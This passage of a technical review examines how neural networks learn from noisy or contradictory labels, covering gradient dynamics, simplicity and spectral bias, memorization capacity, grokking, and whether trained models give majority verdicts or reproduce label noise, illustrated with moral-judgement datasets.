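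The correctly labelled examples lose their advantage as the network learns to fit them. Their push on the network weakens, while the mislabelled examples fit worse and push harder. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin observed this in a network trained to tell sevens from nines in MNIST with 40% of the labels wrong. The ratio of the correct group's push to the mislabelled group's started near 1.5 and fell to about 1 by the point where the error on new digits was lowest. Until then, the network's error on the mislabelled digits, measured against their given labels, rose from 50% towards 100%. It then fell towards zero as the network fitted those labels too.

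Correct labels start with a larger advantage over incorrect ones when there are more classes. A network choosing between ten classes initially gives each a probability of 0.1. A correct label therefore pulls the true class's score up with a strength of 0.9, while an incorrect label pulls it down with a strength of only 0.1. With C classes and a fraction δ of labels incorrect, the initial ratio of total upward to downward pull is (C − 1)(1 − δ)/δ. At 40% noise, this is 13.5 for ten classes and 1.5 for two. Moral datasets with only two labels, "wrong" and "acceptable", lack this benefit because all the errors on a given example go to the one other label.

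The weakness of this proof is its assumption that the two groups keep pushing in exactly opposite directions throughout the early phase. The justification is that in extremely wide networks, the effect of each input on the parameters barely changes during training. Such networks reweight the features they started with and learn hardly any new ones. Practical networks do learn new features, so the two groups' pushes could stop being exactly opposite.

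*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses a two-layer network whose features change. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is a fixed vector whose sign gives the true class, and the noise is random and belongs to that example alone. In the promise accounts, the signal would correspond to the broken promise and the noise to the airport. Each neuron's weights are the sum of their starting values, a multiple γ of the signal, and a multiple ρᵢ of the noise in each example i. So γ measures how much the neuron has learned about the class, and ρᵢ measures how much it has memorized about example i.

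In the first stage, γ and the ρᵢ both grow, but γ stays larger than every ρᵢ. At the end of this stage, the network assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Its error on new inputs is close to zero if the inputs have enough dimensions. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero. For at least a fixed share of the mislabelled examples, the average ρᵢ grows larger than the average γ, so the network switches to the given label. The proof also shows that γ stays positive, so the network keeps the shared pattern even though memorized detail outweighs it on particular inputs.

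Han and colleagues prove that the error on new inputs is then at least half the rate at which labels were flipped (the lower of the two rates, if the classes differ). Their proof builds each new input from the noise of some training example, with fresh noise added. It therefore shows harm only to new cases that resemble a memorized exception. If that exception was about a promised lift to the airport, a new account of such a promise would be at risk of error, but one about a borrowed lawnmower might not be.

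They also trained a deeper network to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR10, with 20% of the labels flipped, and used a standard technique to highlight the pixels that contributed most to its answers on mislabelled images. After 1 and 41 epochs, the highlights traced wings and the outlines of cars. After 81 and 121 epochs, they were scattered, partly over the background. A few highlighted images are weak evidence on their own, but the accuracy curves from the same experiment match the theory. The share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell at first, then rose to 100%.

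### Which functions networks tend to find

The gradient argument is about the order in which a network fits its labels. Simplicity bias is a separate claim about which function the network ends up with, out of all those it could represent, and some of the evidence for it involves no training.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, set a network's parameters at random, recorded which function the network computed, and repeated this a hundred million times. Each function took seven yes-or-no inputs. These could describe a moral case, for example whether someone broke a promise, whether there was an emergency and whether the person let down was a foreigner. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible cases, and a function gives each one of two verdicts, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Simple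 functions turned up over and over. If random parameters produced all functions equally often, a hundred million draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, describe the pattern with a bound. The probability P(f) of getting a function f falls off at least as fast as

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of a compressed description of the function's 128 outputs, and a and b are constants. Complex functions are exponentially less likely individually, but there are exponentially more of them. In an ordinary network the two effects roughly cancel, so that random parameters produce every level of complexity about equally often. A learner that chose uniformly among all functions would almost always end up with a complex one.

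Earlier researchers could show that this bias exists but could not easily change it, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by widening the spread of initial weights in networks with a particular activation function, which makes complex functions more common. They trained networks with the usual strong bias and networks with the weakened bias on 64 of the 128 cases until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and one picked at random does no better than chance on the remaining cases. When the target function was simple, the networks with the usual bias did well, and those with the weakened bias did much worse even though they still favoured simple functions to some extent. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

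In the same paper, Mingard and colleagues also tested contradictory labels. They corrupted none, 25% or 50% of the labels on 1,000 MNIST images and trained networks until the networks reproduced every label. The networks with the stronger bias generalized better, but their advantage shrank as the corruption grew. For networks of this size, the researchers could only show that the results qualitatively resembled the 128-case results, where the calculations are much more complete.

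Random parameters tend to produce simple functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) suggests that this is because a complex function usually requires the parameters to meet more conditions, and each condition shrinks the region of parameter values that produce the function. Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, argues that repeatedly applying simple logical rules in a fully connected structure is enough to produce an exponential bias towards simple functions.

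"Simple" here may not mean what a moral philosopher would mean by it. In one comparison in the 2019 paper, the seven most probable functions were those that copy one of the seven inputs. "Wrong if someone broke a promise" and "wrong if the person let down was not a foreigner" are both functions of this kind, and the bias favours neither. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) adds that random networks favour functions whose output stays the same under large changes to the input, and that not all simple functions are likely.

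Studies of frequency also provide evidence about the order in which networks learn. Any function is a sum of waves, some of which vary slowly across the whole range of inputs (low frequencies) while others rise and fall over short distances (high frequencies). Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that networks learn low frequencies faster. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), which deals with solving differential equations, reports the same order across different network structures, loss functions and optimization methods, and the opposite order in classical iterative solvers. An isolated exception is a high-frequency feature, because a function that outputs "wrong" for hundreds of similar accounts and "acceptable" for one among them has to change its output and change it back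 within a short distance.

A good classifier seems to be smooth around typical examples but can change sharply elsewhere. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured frequencies in modern image classifiers and found that training changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR10 tended to raise frequencies overall but lower them close to the examples of each class.

The frequency results fit the gradient account well. Many examples push the network in the same direction when it learns a slow wave, whereas only the few examples under a narrow spike push it to learn the spike. The results from random parameters are less closely connected to the gradient account. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that gradient descent finds particular functions about as often as random sampling would if one kept only the samples that fit the training data. This evidence concerns the function that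 training ends with and reveals little about how training reaches it.

For cleaning labels, it matters whether a preference for simplicity can override the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues use "regularization" for giving up some fit to the data in return for simplicity, and "inductive bias" for a preference among models that fit the data equally well. Mingard and colleagues measured an inductive bias, because they trained their networks until no errors remained. However strong this bias is, it cannot stop a network from reproducing a label that training forces it to fit. At most, it selects a function that fits the exceptions while changing the other answers as little as possible. For the network to label the two exceptional promise accounts "wrong" as well, training has to stop, or something has to limit it, before the features specific to those accounts determine the network's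 answers for them.

### Where the order weakens or reverses

The gradient contains no information about which labels the theorems define as clean or noisy. Clean labels have an early advantage because there are more of them. All three analyses assume that wrong labels make up less than half of each class or of the whole dataset. If eight of ten annotators missed the sentence about the injured cyclist, and annotators overlook emergencies in most other accounts too, the network learns to overlook emergencies first and fits the careful annotators' labels last, for the same reason.

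The proofs also assume that errors are random. The mislabelled examples of a class then look like its correctly labelled ones, so their pushes line up and cancel. Errors caused by prejudice are not random. Suppose the two hundred "acceptable" labels in the thousand accounts fall on exactly those that involve a foreigner. At the start, the weight on that feature receives a total push of 200 × 0.5 = 100 towards "acceptable". The general rule about promises receives 300 towards "wrong", and the private features of a single account receive 0.5. So the network learns the prejudice a third as fast as the rule and two hundred times as fast as a random error. Han and colleagues say their analysis does not cover errors that depend on the input, and the order of learning is less clear when the errors come from real annotators.

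Learning an example late also doesn't mean that its label was wrong. The digits that Arpit and colleagues found to be misclassified in nearly every run came from an ordinary dataset, and most were presumably just untypical. A sound moral distinction that applies to five accounts in a thousand also contributes little to the gradient. Five thoughtful verdicts about a rare kind of emergency affect it in much the same way as five related mistakes.

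The order reverses in a phenomenon called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues described it in 2022 after training small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks reproduced the training answers early but did badly on problems they had not seen. They began to solve those much later, in some cases after hundreds of times as many training steps.

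This need not contradict the gradient account, which depends on examples with the same answer having something in common that the network can already detect. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 and 11 + 3 both come to 2, but the two problems share no numbers. Training on them changes different weights until the network has built features that reveal the connection, and memorizing each answer is quicker than building those features. Some moral principles may be similarly hard to detect. Breaking a promise to a friend and dodging a train fare could both be wrong because they take advantage of other people's cooperation, but descriptions of them share few words or circumstances. A network starting from scratch might memorize the verdicts on both before it finds the principle. Stopping training early to keep it from learning the exceptions would then keep it from learning the principle too.

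## How exceptions are memorized and how much capacity they take

If a network had room for the rule about promises but not for a list of the accounts that are exceptions, it would answer "wrong" for all of those accounts, and its limited capacity would clean the labels. Whether this can happen to a large model depends mostly on how its capacity compares with the space the exceptions need.

### The size of the list

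Suppose a rule gives the label of most of N examples, and a share ε of them are exceptions that fall at random. A model that has learned the rule then only needs a record of which examples break it. For large N, the shortest such record takes about

N × H(ε) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε).

H is the binary entropy, which is zero when there are no exceptions and reaches one bit per example when half the labels are exceptions. When 20% are exceptions, it is 0.72 bits, equal to the loss that remained when ten annotators split eight to two on one text. A model that cannot tell the examples apart has an average loss of H bits per label. Memorizing the exceptions removes that loss but requires storing H bits per example once.

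Delphi, a model that judges everyday acts, was trained on about 1.7 million verdicts. If 20% of those were random exceptions to some rule, listing the exceptions would take about 0.72 bits per verdict. The full list would be about 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes, which is smaller than most photos on a phone.

With K possible labels, the list must also record each exception's wrong label, which adds at most ε log₂(K − 1) bits per example. For five labels, the total rises to 1.9 million bits. Exceptions that follow a pattern take fewer bits to record.

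### How much a parameter can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small language models on random sequences of tokens, the units in which such models read text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. Because the sequences have no patterns, a model can predict one better than chance only if it has memorized it. After training, the researchers calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the data with the model's predictions than without them, and counted the difference as the amount memorized.

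As the number of training sequences increased, the amount memorized grew until it reached a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of parameters. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits. The overall estimate was 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate, the 1.2 million bits would fit into about 340,000 parameters. A model with a billion parameters has room for almost three thousand such lists.

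The estimate is rough, but a billion-parameter model has far more capacity than the list needs. Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits held no data. An earlier estimate by other researchers was about 2 bits. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used random labels on short inputs, which resemble verdicts more closely than random text does, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter in small networks. At that rate the list needs just 1.6 million parameters, and the rate would have to be too high by a factor of more than six hundred for a billion-parameter model to run out of room.

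A better objection is that large models are already full. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes. When Morris and colleagues trained their own models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity ran out. With more text, the models memorized less and learned more of the patterns that passages share. The researchers suggest this may be because a full model has to share information between examples to save space.

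So limited capacity can favour general patterns over exceptions, and this may well happen to a moral verdict that occurs once in trillions of tokens. Capacity should matter much less when engineers train the same model repeatedly on a separate set of verdicts. The list of exceptions would take up about one part in 23,000 of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity, so storing it would displace very little.

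### Why a network with room may still leave exceptions out

A network with enough capacity to memorize its exceptions does not always memorize them first, or at all. When Song and Ye trained networks on division in modular arithmetic, networks with more than enough capacity to memorize the answers still learned the rule without memorizing first.

Whether a network showed grokking seemed to depend on how fast it memorized compared with how fast it learned the rule. For each network size, Song and Ye measured how many passes through the data the network needed to fit random labels and how many it needed to solve unseen division problems. Small networks learned the rule faster than they memorized, while the large networks that showed grokking memorized faster. The predicted crossover size, where the two speeds were equal, was consistently somewhat off from the size at which grokking began, but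 the two sizes rose and fell together.

The time needed to memorize depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. It was roughly

12 × e^(11.1 f)

passes through the data. Labels that would fill half the capacity took about 3,100 passes, and labels that would fill a tenth took about 37. For 1.7 million verdicts and a model with billions of parameters, f is far below the range that Song and Ye tested, but the trend suggests that memorization would be quick. More data had the opposite effect. On their largest sets of problems, no size of network memorized first in all ten runs.

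Engineers can also discourage memorization directly. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks on addition in modular arithmetic with 35% of the answers replaced at random. Without any restraint, a network memorized the corrupted answers and still solved nearly all unseen problems. The researchers then added weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Now accuracy on the training labels levelled off near 65%, while accuracy on unseen problems was 100%. For the corrupted problems, the network gave the true sum, which it had never seen. Space had not run out, since the same network could hold all the corrupted answers when the penalty was absent. The penalty presumably made it more costly to keep weights that served only a few examples. (With too much weight decay, the network eventually failed on everything.)

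### How a memorized error is stored

A network that memorizes its exceptions might store them separately from the rule, like a list of special cases to check first. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two tasks whose correct answers and intermediate steps were known.

Du and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch on each of two tasks. The first was adding two four-digit numbers. Of 40,000 training sums, 2,000 had a wrong total that differed from the true one in every digit. The second was answering questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Answering this requires finding that Adam's mentor is Drew and then that Drew has a crush on Helen. The training text stated these facts separately and also included 6,400 such questions, 5% of them with a randomly chosen person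 as the answer.

They tracked the 2,000 sums with wrong labels through training, focusing on the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000 the network gave the correct digit for nearly all of them, although its training data contained only wrong totals for these sums. At about step 5,000 it began switching to the wrong digits. By the end it reproduced nearly all the wrong labels and still solved nearly all unseen sums. The questions about people followed the same order, except that accuracy on the correct answers never reached 100% before memorization began.

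This is the order that the gradient account predicts for random errors. Du and colleagues then found that when the network gave a memorized wrong answer, it had partly computed the correct one and then replaced it. A transformer processes its input in layers, and applying its final output step to an earlier layer shows which answer that layer favours. Just before the last layer, the top answer was the correct first digit for about 50% of the wrongly labelled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be correct about 22% of the time. After the last layer, the top answer was the correct digit for about 0% of these sums and the memorized digit for about 100%.

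For the questions about people, Du and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes in a network's internal numbers. Using numbers from partway through the network, the probe could identify the correct person for more than 30% of the wrongly labelled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. The researchers could also get correct answers from the addition network by supplying the first digit of the true total for a memorized sum, after which the network usually completed the rest.

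The wrong answers depended partly on the correct reasoning. A network could memorize a wrong name for the question about Adam by linking the question directly to the name, without identifying Adam's mentor. Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the network's internal numbers by deleting the directions from which a probe could read it. This substantially lowered the probability of the memorized answers, especially when they did it in an early layer. The probability of correct answers to unseen questions fell more, so the memorized answers also drew on other information.

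Disabling individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, gave a similar result. Some heads were essential for working out correct answers, but disabling them only moderately weakened the memorized answers. If the network stored exceptions in a lookup table with a single key for each entry, recall should have failed more abruptly.

Du and colleagues traced an exception in the addition network to individual neurons. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before memorization, the neuron that mattered most for this example was strongly active for totals between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards it kept this general pattern, but its activity for this one sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. The researchers call such small local changes "outlier heuristics". When they restored the neurons' earlier activity, the network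 lost much of its ability to reproduce the wrong totals, and its accuracy on unseen sums returned to 100%.

They also found that a deeper but narrower network could not memorize all the wrong sums. Insufficient capacity is unlikely to be the reason. Recording which 2,000 sums are wrong, and what their totals are, takes about 36,000 bits. A standard transformer of that shape has about 1.6 million parameters, which could store more than thirty times that much even at Song and Ye's lower rate. The network may only have needed more training.

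Du and colleagues saw correct answers being replaced in the same way in a larger network, also trained from scratch, with half a billion parameters. Their results cover random errors at rates of 2 to 10%, and they expect the network's ability to solve new problems to collapse eventually as the rate rises.

### A rule hidden under mostly wrong labels

Much higher rates of wrong labels need not destroy the rule inside the network. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. At 80%, about 1,300 of the roughly 6,400 training answers were correct. Large networks reproduced both the right and wrong labels and did badly on unseen problems, as if they had learned no rule.

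But a network can do this kind of addition by treating each number as an angle. Adding two numbers adds their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, as on the clock. The weights of a neuron that works this way rise and fall in a regular wave as the number goes from 0 to 112. Liu and Lu therefore kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights and deleted the rest. The stripped network solved nearly all unseen problems. The deleted part, run as its own network, still fitted many of the wrong labels but contributed little to solving new problems.

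The network still learned the rule because the errors were spread over 112 wrong answers. For each problem, the label had a 20% chance of being the correct answer and about a 0.7% chance of being any particular wrong one. If there were only two possible labels and 80% of the training labels were wrong, the network would learn the opposite rule.

Liu and Lu's networks also learned the exceptions before the rule, the opposite order from Du and colleagues' networks. They fitted all the training labels quickly but became good at unseen problems only much later. At the start, they even fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. Liu and Lu reported the same for handwritten digits, but that evidence is weak. After one pass through the data, the network reproduced 11% of the wrong labels, about what guessing achieves with ten digits, and 3% of the correct ones. After the second pass,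 it reproduced 6% of the wrong labels and 46% of the correct ones.

Among these small networks, the smallest could not fit all the labels and often gave the true answer to problems with wrong labels. Networks with barely enough capacity to memorize every label did worst on unseen problems, and larger ones did better. Shrinking a network could therefore prevent it from memorizing some exceptions, but a network slightly too large for this may do worse than one that is far too large.

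Both sets of experiments show that a network can contain a consistent rule and still give contradictory answers. A moral model could likewise represent breaking a promise as wrong in every account, yet answer "acceptable" for the lift to the airport because of a change that affects little besides that account. Its answers to the training cases would then be as inconsistent as the annotators' labels, even if it judged most new cases consistently.

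Extracting the rule is harder. Liu and Lu's filter relied on knowing in advance that the solution would consist of waves. When they instead selected whole neurons, using a general measure of each neuron's strength, performance on unseen problems improved much less, because the rule was spread across neurons that also stored exceptions. Their filter was also less effective on a transformer, where it raised accuracy on unseen problems from 76.8% to 87.8%. Du and colleagues needed the correct answers to train their probes. For moral verdicts, people don't agree on what form the rule should take or on all the correct answers. One could train a probe on verdicts that nearly everyone shares, but no label could confirm its outputs on disputed cases.

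### Exceptions worth memorizing

All the exceptions in these experiments were errors, so dropping them could only help, but exceptions in real data may be correct. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that a learner often has to memorize isolated labels, including some wrong ones, to be as accurate as possible.

Feldman measures how far a training method memorizes the label yᵢ of an example xᵢ as

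Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained with the example] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without it],

where h is the trained model and the probabilities allow for randomness in training. If networks trained with the airport account call it "acceptable" 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, the score is 0.85. A label that follows from the other examples scores close to zero, however well the network fits it.

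The argument assumes that data consist of many distinct kinds of example, a few common and a great many rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species seen from many angles. Some kinds will appear only once in a dataset of n examples. If such a kind is so rare that it will never appear again, memorizing the example's label is useless, but if it makes up about one in n cases, memorizing the label helps with future cases. The learner cannot distinguish these two situations from a single example. If kinds of the second sort are common enough taken together, the best policy is to memorize the label in both situations.

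Feldman proves that, in a simple model of this situation,

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (number of single examples not fitted),

where τ₁ is the share of future cases that one should expect to belong to a kind seen exactly once. Take 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With two labels, a learner that merely guesses on these examples makes errors on 4% more of all cases than the best possible learner, which itself errs on 8.5%. With ten labels the difference is about 7 points. If hardly any kinds have a frequency near one in n, the cost almost disappears.

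Wrong labels weaken the argument for memorization but don't remove it. Feldman shows that the extra error from not fitting an example shrinks in proportion to the margin between the probability that its label is correct and the probability of the most likely alternative. As long as the given label is more likely to be correct than any other, the learner should fit it. But when a mislabelled example has many similar examples around it, their labels reveal the correct answer, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. This is the case for an ordinary broken promise carelessly labelled "acceptable".

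Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They trained thousands of networks on random selections of the training data and compared networks trained with and without a given example. In ImageNet, about 32% of the examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these examples lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing an equally large random set.

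That difference is small, perhaps because the memorized images included mislabelled ones as well as unusual but correct ones. There is more direct support: for 1,298 of about 50,000 test images, a single training image markedly changed the networks' accuracy. In most of the pairs the researchers inspected, the training and test images looked clearly alike.

Arpit and colleagues concluded that learning does not require memorization, because in their experiments some training methods made networks worse at fitting random labels but hardly less accurate on new data. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on new images, so they must have memorized many of those labels.

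There is less evidence beyond images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites those results as support but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. It also warns that memorizing errors may do harm when there are many of them.

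Moral situations plausibly have a long tail too. Suppose that in one of 1.7 million accounts, someone breaks a promise to keep a friend's secret after learning that a child is in danger, and the annotator labels this "acceptable". Under the general rule about promises, the label would be "wrong", so the annotator's label could be a mistake or the dataset's only evidence of a real exception to that rule.

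Which is more likely depends on two numbers. Let q be the probability, before anyone sees the label, that a case of this kind is a genuine exception, and let s be the rate at which annotators slip in either direction. The probability that the exception is genuine, given the label "acceptable", is

q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s].

An exception is more likely than not to be genuine exactly when q, the share of rare kinds of case that are genuine exceptions, is greater than s, the annotator's error rate. The kidney experiments of Boerstler and colleagues suggest values of s around 0.01 for clear cases and 0.15 for close calls. If one in twenty rare kinds of case is a genuine exception, a single "acceptable" label on a clear case is 84% likely to mark a genuine exception. On a close call the probability is only 23%, so the learner should keep to the rule. The calculation assumes that each case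 has a correct answer.

Ordinary training involves no such calculation, and a large network can memorize both slips and genuine exceptions. A penalty on memorization doesn't distinguish them either, so it would remove the warning about the child as readily as the slip. A second annotator would help more. If that person independently judged the close call "acceptable" too, the probability of a genuine exception would rise from 23% to 63%.

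## Whether a trained model gives the majority verdict or reproduces the disagreement

A network trained on a thousand accounts of broken promises, with eight hundred labelled "wrong" and a random two hundred labelled "acceptable", may answer "wrong" to every new account. It may instead answer "wrong" to about four in five and "acceptable" to the rest, although nothing in the accounts justifies the difference. Experiments support both outcomes. The result depends on how far engineers train the network and how they turn its probabilities into an answer.

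### Learning from mostly random labels

The best-known evidence for robustness comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. For handwritten digits, they added 100 for each correctly labelled image, so about 11 labels in every 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 if every label were random. A small image network trained on this data recognised 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels per correct one, a larger network reached 85%. On ImageNet, with five per correct one, the right category was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

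The networks could do this because the random labels were spread evenly. At α = 100, each digit's correct label makes up 10.9% of the labels on its images and each of the nine wrong labels makes up 9.9%, so the correct label is always the most common, though by only one percentage point. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the weight updates from random labels roughly cancel within each batch of training examples. Larger batches made the networks more robust, which supports this explanation. So does the finding that accuracy did not fall as α rose when the researchers replaced the random labels with a formula for their exact average effect.

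A network needs many examples to detect a small lead. To recognise 90% of new digits, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one (α = 10), and about 10,000 when α was 50. In general, the number of correct labels needed grew slightly faster than α. This is close to what simple vote counting predicts. Among αn random labels, chance creates an imbalance of around √(αn). The n correct labels have to exceed that imbalance by a fixed factor, so n has to grow in proportion to α. The total number of labels then grows roughly with the square of α, from 22,000 to 510,000 in this example.

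A moral dataset may therefore have plenty of labels for ordinary broken promises but far too few for a rare kind of emergency, even if annotators make mistakes equally often on both.

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others, with twenty noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. It made little difference whether the wrong labels were for digits that look similar. Similarity between labels may matter more for text. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates that 3.5% symmetric noise lowers a text classifier's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and that the same amount of noise between easily confused labels lowers it by 1.3 points. The second kind of noise probably does more harm because the errors fall where the classifier already has trouble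 telling the labels apart.

### The threshold for symmetric noise

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, worked out how much symmetric noise a network can tolerate. Let p_k be the probability that the reference label of an input is k, and let δ be the noise rate. With K possible labels, annotators then give the label k with probability

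q_k = δ/(K − 1) + [1 − δK/(K − 1)] p_k.

As long as the factor in square brackets is positive, a larger p_k means a larger q_k, so the noise narrows the differences between labels but leaves their order unchanged. The factor is positive when

δ < (K − 1)/K.

When errors are spread evenly among the wrong labels, a classifier that knows the noisy proportions and gives the likeliest label makes the same choice as one that knows the true probabilities, as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong with ten possible labels, or 50% with two. In the digit experiment with a hundred random labels for each correct one, 89.1% of the labels were wrong, just under the limit.

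The theorem assumes symmetric noise, unlimited data, a network whose probabilities converge on the true proportions of the noisy labels, and a classifier that always gives the most likely label. Earlier proofs show that the probabilities do converge this way for some networks, including some with more parameters than examples, if engineers choose suitable starting weights, step sizes and numbers of steps.

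The limit is lower when the noise is less evenly spread across classes. When Priebe and colleagues gave all of a class's incorrect labels to one other class, the limit dropped to 50% even with ten classes. With two labels, unequal error rates can change the majority answer at noise levels well below 50%. Suppose careful annotators call an act "wrong" with probability p, but annotators reluctant to condemn change one "wrong" in five to "acceptable". The probability of "wrong" in the data is then 0.8p, which exceeds one half only if p is above 0.625. A classifier that had learned the proportions perfectly would answer "acceptable" for an act that careful annotators call "wrong" 60% of the time. According to an older result that Priebe and colleagues cite, noise like this can raise the error by up to two thirds, however much data there is.

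When there are only two possible labels, the theorem guarantees little more than that the majority verdict is right when the majority is right. It is useful because it shows that a network can recover that verdict from one label per case, without first collecting several votes on each.

### Networks that reproduce the errors

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, got a very different result. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made only 3% of the labels wrong. They then trained a network until it reproduced every training label and tested it on new photographs. It classified about 30% of the new cats as objects and treated the other animals more or less normally, although the training labels did not identify which animals were cats.

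Since 70% of the cats were labeled "animal", the reasoning behind the theorem implies that a classifier should have called every cat an animal. Nakkiran and Bansal looked for a tipping point by relabeling a growing share of one class as another. The network's error rate rose steadily and stayed close to the share of wrong labels. A classifier that gives the majority label would have kept the original label for the whole class until that share passed 50%, then switched to the new one.

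They describe such a network as behaving like a sampler. It answers as if it drew each verdict at random from the labels that similar inputs received. Their general conjecture is that, for networks that reproduce all their training labels,

(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y).

Here y is the label in the data, f(x) is the network's answer, and L(x) is any grouping of the inputs that the same kind of network could learn from the same number of examples. Within each group, the network's answers should appear in about the same proportions as the labels. An image network can learn to recognise cats, so the errors it learns from mislabelled cats appear only on cats. In a simpler network that confused cats with dogs even when trained on correct labels, the errors spread beyond cats.

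The reason is easier to see in a much simpler method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one. If 30% of the stored cats are labelled "object", the nearest stored cat will have that label about 30% of the time. Nakkiran and Bansal proved their conjecture for this classifier under mild conditions. For neural networks they have only experiments, which suggest that interpolation makes a network behave locally in a similar way.

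The network is deterministic, but its errors depend on which examples happened to be in the training data. Preliminary experiments suggest that retraining on fresh data changes which animals it gets wrong. In the promise example, such a model would always condemn one person for failing to give a lift to the station and always excuse another for failing to give a lift to the hospital, so its verdicts would be no more principled than the labels.

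One might expect simpler networks to avoid this, since a rule without exceptions is simpler than a rule with them. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved otherwise for one kind of network, which has at least sixteen layers, takes yes-or-no inputs and has weights of only zero or one. They considered the smallest network of a given depth that reproduces all the training labels. If a share ε of two-valued labels is flipped at random, then with enough data its disagreement with fresh noisy labels approaches

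2ε(1 − ε).

When each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, the smallest network that fits the data disagrees with about 32% of new noisy labels, while always following the rule would give 20%. The network is wrong on about 20% of new cases when measured against the correct labels, as a sampler that reproduced the noise at random would be. The same holds for a network picked at random from all those that fit the data. The proof excludes datasets in which the same input has opposite labels.

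The smallest network that fits every training label also gets some new cases wrong, because confining the exceptions to the training data would take extra weights to distinguish training cases from new ones. It takes fewer weights to implement a complicated function that flips about a fifth of all possible answers and happens to flip the mislabelled ones in training. A preference for simplicity can therefore spread random errors to new cases if the network must first fit every label.

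### How far training went

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, found both behaviours in the same networks at different points in training. They call overfitting "benign" if the error on new cases approaches the lowest achievable as the data grow, "catastrophic" if it approaches the error of guessing, and "tempered" if it settles in between. They trained networks to distinguish images of zeros from images of ones, with some labels flipped. When they stopped training at the best moment, the error approached zero as they added data, even with substantial noise. When they trained until the networks reproduced every label, adding data did not remove the error, which rose roughly linearly with the noise, by about one percentage point for each extra point of flipped labels.

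This happened even when every input had the same correct label, as it would if the only rule were "breaking a promise is wrong" and the dataset contained only broken promises. Networks trained to reproduce a few flipped labels still did not give the correct label to every new input.

This largely reconciles the two sets of results. Before memorization, the network gives "wrong" a probability near 0.8, so its most likely answer is the majority verdict. After it has memorized each label, its probabilities are usually close to zero or one, and the 80% appears instead as the share of new accounts it calls "wrong".

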